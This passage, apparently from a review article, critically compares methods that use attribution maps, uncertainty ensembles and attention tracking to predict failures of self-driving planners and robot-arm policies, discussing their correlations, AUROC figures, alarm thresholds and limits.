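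They tested this on nuScenes, a public collection of recorded drives, with two measures of risk. One is the average distance between the planned path and the path the human driver took. The other is whether the planned path would overlap a labelled obstacle. The table shows rank correlations with the first:

| Predictor | BridgeAD | UniAD | GenAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy | 0.285 | 0.219 | 0.035 |
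| Variance within cameras | 0.093 | 0.197 | 0.298 |
| Imbalance between cameras | 0.144 | 0.128 | 0.048 |
| All three statistics | 0.310 | 0.299 | 0.307 |
| All three, from RISE maps | 0.205 | 0.226 | 0.292 |
| The car's speed | 0.061 | 0.399 | 0.007 |

Together, the three statistics predict failure about equally well for every planner, but the best single statistic depends on the planner. Entropy is the best of the three for BridgeAD but nearly useless for GenAD, where variance works best. The best statistic also depends on the map used. With RISE maps, the imbalance between cameras works best for GenAD.

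Yang and colleagues flipped signs so that every value in their tables is positive. The tables therefore don't show whether concentrated attribution was associated with higher risk, as the researchers expected, or whether the direction of the association was the same for all three planners.

For predicted collisions, the three statistics together had an AUROC of about 0.77. This is the chance that a randomly chosen moment with a predicted collision gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen moment without one. The AUROC stayed between 0.76 and 0.78 when the researchers fitted the model on 80% of the scenes and tested it on the rest. The held-out scenes came from the same dataset, and the researchers fitted a separate model for each planner.

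An alarm with an AUROC of 0.77 would still be poor. If the scores for safe and unsafe moments follow two bell curves of equal width, a threshold with 5% false alarms would catch about 27% of the collisions. With 100 collisions in 10,000 moments, that means 27 correct alarms and 495 false ones. The results for large path errors are somewhat better. Flagging the riskiest 10% of held-out moments caught 40–42% of the worst tenth of path errors, four times as many as flagging at random would.

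The last row of the table shows that a measure can predict error well while explaining little. On UniAD, the car's current speed predicted path error better than all three attribution statistics, each of which required a 21-minute search, probably because a fast car covers more ground and so its errors in metres are larger. Adding the attribution statistics to speed and nine other facts about the scene raised the correlation from 0.405 to 0.478, so the maps added some predictive information that those facts lacked.

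Yang and colleagues conclude that the maps also beat these ten facts on the other two planners, but the models using the ten facts were probably fitted badly, which makes the maps look better by comparison. A well-fitted model should not do much worse than its best input. On GenAD, a model using all ten had an AUROC of 0.477 for collisions, which is worse than chance, while speed alone reached 0.648. On BridgeAD, the correlation with path error was 0.071 for all ten together and 0.155 for one of them alone.

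All the data are open loop, so a predicted collision means a planned path crosses an obstacle's recorded position. A real car would replan many times before reaching the obstacle. Yang and colleagues warn against reading the AUROC as a safety certificate.

### Warnings before a simulated car leaves the road

Researchers have tried to use attribution maps to warn of model failure since at least 2019. In *Predicting Model Failure using Saliency Maps in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2019), a second network learned to predict PilotNet's steering error. It predicted the error better from attribution maps than from the camera images.

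In *ThirdEye*, Stocco, Nunes and colleagues (2022) tested this in closed loop, with a steering network called DAVE-2 driving in a simulator. They made a map for each frame by averaging gradients over 20 noisy copies of the image. They scored the maps in three ways: by average brightness, by average change since the previous frame, and by how badly a network trained on maps from normal driving reconstructed them. They fitted a gamma distribution to the scores from normal laps and set the alarm threshold at its 95th percentile, so about 5% of normal windows should cause an alarm.

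The car left the track 349 times in 71 laps. In 51 laps the weather or light differed from the sunny training conditions, and the other 20 used networks with deliberately introduced faults. The change score raised an alarm up to three seconds before the car left the track in 99% of cases, and the reconstruction score did so in 96%. With either score, only 44% of the alarms were correct. The paper is inconsistent about whether false alarms were counted in normal or abnormal conditions, so the 44% is hard to relate to the intended false alarm rate of 5%.

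The change score has a surprising property. For maps h with n values, the paper defines it as

(1/n) Σᵢ [hₜ(i) − hₜ₋₁(i)]

which equals the average brightness of the new map minus that of the old one. If the highlighting moves from the lane line to a lake without getting brighter or dimmer, as might happen in the "attention shift" reported in Duckietown, the score is zero. Unless the program takes absolute values that the formula omits, one of the two best alarms ignores where the network is looking. It responds to how sensitive the steering is to the image as a whole. Average brightness, which also ignores location, did almost as well overall.

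Two years later, *Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification* (Grewal, Tonella and Stocco, 2024) retested ThirdEye with the same simulator and sets of failures. It compared ThirdEye with SelfOracle, which raises an alarm when a camera image looks unlike the training images, and with ensembles, groups of separately trained steering networks whose disagreement raises an alarm. In the table, recall is the share of failures with an alarm, precision is the share of alarms that are correct, and F3 combines the two with much more weight on recall.

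| Predictor | Study | Precision | Recall | F3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ThirdEye, change score | 2022 | 44% | 99% | 85% |
| SelfOracle | 2022 | 31% | 86% | 57% |
| ThirdEye, change score | 2024 | 24% | 88% | 66% |
| SelfOracle | 2024 | 60% | 79% | 75% |
| Ensemble of 5 networks | 2024 | 78% | 94% | 90% |
| Ensemble of 50 networks | 2024 | 96% | 94% | 94% |

The ranking of ThirdEye and SelfOracle reversed after Grewal and colleagues measured time windows by each recording's actual frame rate, instead of always using 15 frames, and tried several thresholds for each method. An advantage that disappears after such changes would be a weak basis for choosing a safety monitor.

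The averages don't show that the better method depended on the type of failure. ThirdEye still did better on the faulty networks, with an F3 of 84% against SelfOracle's 57%, while SelfOracle did better in extreme weather, with 92% against 66%. SelfOracle examines only the image, so it can detect snow but has no information about faults inside the network.

The ensembles were the best predictors, but they don't explain anything about the network that failed. They appear to have scored images recorded while other networks, including the faulty ones, were driving. They could still predict those failures, perhaps because a car drifting out of its lane records unusual views of the road, and the outputs of the ensemble's members differ on such images. They were also about 105 times as fast as ThirdEye.

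### Stopping a robot arm early

*OGAM* uses the location of attention much more directly. It monitors four VLAs (OpenVLA, OpenVLA-OFT, UniVLA and π₀.₅) on ten simulated kitchen tasks. Each time the policy chooses an action, the monitor weights the attention by gradients, so that attention with more influence on the action counts for more. It then divides the total among the objects named in the instruction, the strongest competing object, all other objects, and the gripper.

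The monitor compares these shares over time with those from one successful run of the same task. Runs can differ in speed, so the monitor uses dynamic time warping, which stretches parts of one series to match the other while keeping the order of events. One measure rises when attention leaves the expected sequence, and another stays high if the sequence never finishes. After an initial two seconds, the robot stops if either measure stays above its threshold for three seconds.

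The test kept the scenes and tasks the same and reworded the instructions in 130 ways:

| Policy | Failed runs stopped | Successful runs stopped | Median time of stop | Failed runs stopped using actions only | Threshold height |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 58 of 67 (87%) | 3 of 63 | 10.3 s | 72% | 1.99 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 13 of 15 (87%) | 5 of 115 | 9.6 s | 80% | 1.79 |
| UniVLA | 24 of 25 (96%) | 3 of 105 | 11.5 s | 100% | 2.83 |
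| π₀.₅ | 11 of 11 (100%) | 5 of 119 | 5.0 s | 100% | 2.04 |

The number of false stops is low largely because of how the researchers set the threshold. For π₀.₅, they scored each of the 119 successful runs and set the threshold at the 114th smallest score, which leaves five runs above it. They excluded each run when calculating its own score, but a new set of successful runs would be a stronger test.

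The detection rates should be compared with those of a simple timer. A run counts as failed if the robot hasn't finished after 20 seconds, so every failed run lasts 20 seconds. A timer set to the duration within which 95% of successful runs finish would also stop about 5% of successful runs, and it would catch every failure as long as that duration is under 20 seconds. The monitor's value therefore depends on how early it stops the robot. For π₀.₅, the median stop came at 5.0 seconds, the earliest the rule allows, which a timer could hardly match. However, that median comes from only 11 failures, and the paper doesn't compare the monitor with a timer.

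In the "actions only" column, the same procedure compares the robot's movements instead of its attention. It caught 96 of the 118 failures, compared with 106 for attention. All of the difference came from OpenVLA. On the other three policies, the two signals caught 48 failures each. Using only the share of attention on the named objects, without the other three shares or the time warping, did much worse, catching between 40% and 82% of failures.

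In most of the failures that the monitor did not detect, the policy attended to the right object, but the gripper missed it. Better maps would not help with these failures. In some of the false stops, attention moved to the target a second earlier than in the reference run, and the robot went on to succeed.

### New instructions

The same study gave the robots 87 new combinations of actions and objects, such as putting a familiar object in an unfamiliar place. Of these, 24 were feasible, and none of the four policies completed any of them. The monitor therefore had no successful runs to use as a reference, so the study measured OpenVLA's attention differently. The gripper engaged with the named object in 23 of the 87 runs. The median share of early attention on that object was 0.26 in those runs and 0.06 in the others, and this share separated the two groups with an AUC of 0.79.

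This suggests that early attention helps predict which object the robot will approach. It can't show whether attention predicts success at a new task, because there were no successes. The paper reports that the monitor rejected all 87 runs, but a monitor that rejects every run would give the same result.

None of these predictors has been tested on a physical robot or a moving car. *OGAM* comes closer to hardware conditions by replacing the simulator's object outlines with ones from image-segmentation software. Detection fell by at most five percentage points when the gripper's outline still came from the simulator. When the software outlined the gripper too, it often included the arm, and detection for UniVLA fell from 96% to 84%.

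### Method, statistic and threshold

Some parts of these predictors worked on more than one agent, while the researchers had to fit others again:

| Work | Used unchanged | Chosen or fitted for each agent |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | One policy only | Cut-off of 10%, chosen on the test tasks |
| Yang and colleagues | Search method and three statistics, on three planners | Weight of each statistic |
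| Stocco and colleagues | Map, score and threshold, on one network and 20 faulty versions | Nothing |
| *OGAM* | Four attention shares and timing rules, on four policies | Threshold height and reference runs |

The methods transferred most easily. The three statistics transferred only as a set, because a planner's path errors might show up in any of them. Their meaning is also uncertain. Yang and colleagues expected attribution to be concentrated before a failure, while Stocco and colleagues expected it to be scattered. Both could be right, because a planner may depend too much on one parked car, while a steering network in snow may respond to the whole background. An engineer therefore can't treat a compact map as reassuring or alarming without first checking whether compact maps have preceded failures in that agent.

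Only ThirdEye applied a fitted threshold to other networks. It set the threshold using normal laps by the original network, and the change score then caught every failure by the faulty versions. But the paper also reports that the faulty networks were uncertain throughout. The alarm may therefore have detected a bad network rather than the moments when it was about to leave the road.

The thresholds in *OGAM* differ too much between policies to share. Using UniVLA's threshold of 2.83 on OpenVLA-OFT would miss more failures, and using OpenVLA-OFT's 1.79 on UniVLA would stop more successful runs. Each new policy therefore needs its own successful runs to set a threshold. With a 5% target, the monitor's formula needs at least 19 of them to give a usable value. A robot that succeeds in 24% of its attempts, as π₀.₅ did on Zhang and colleagues' unseen tasks, would need about 80 trials to collect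 that many.
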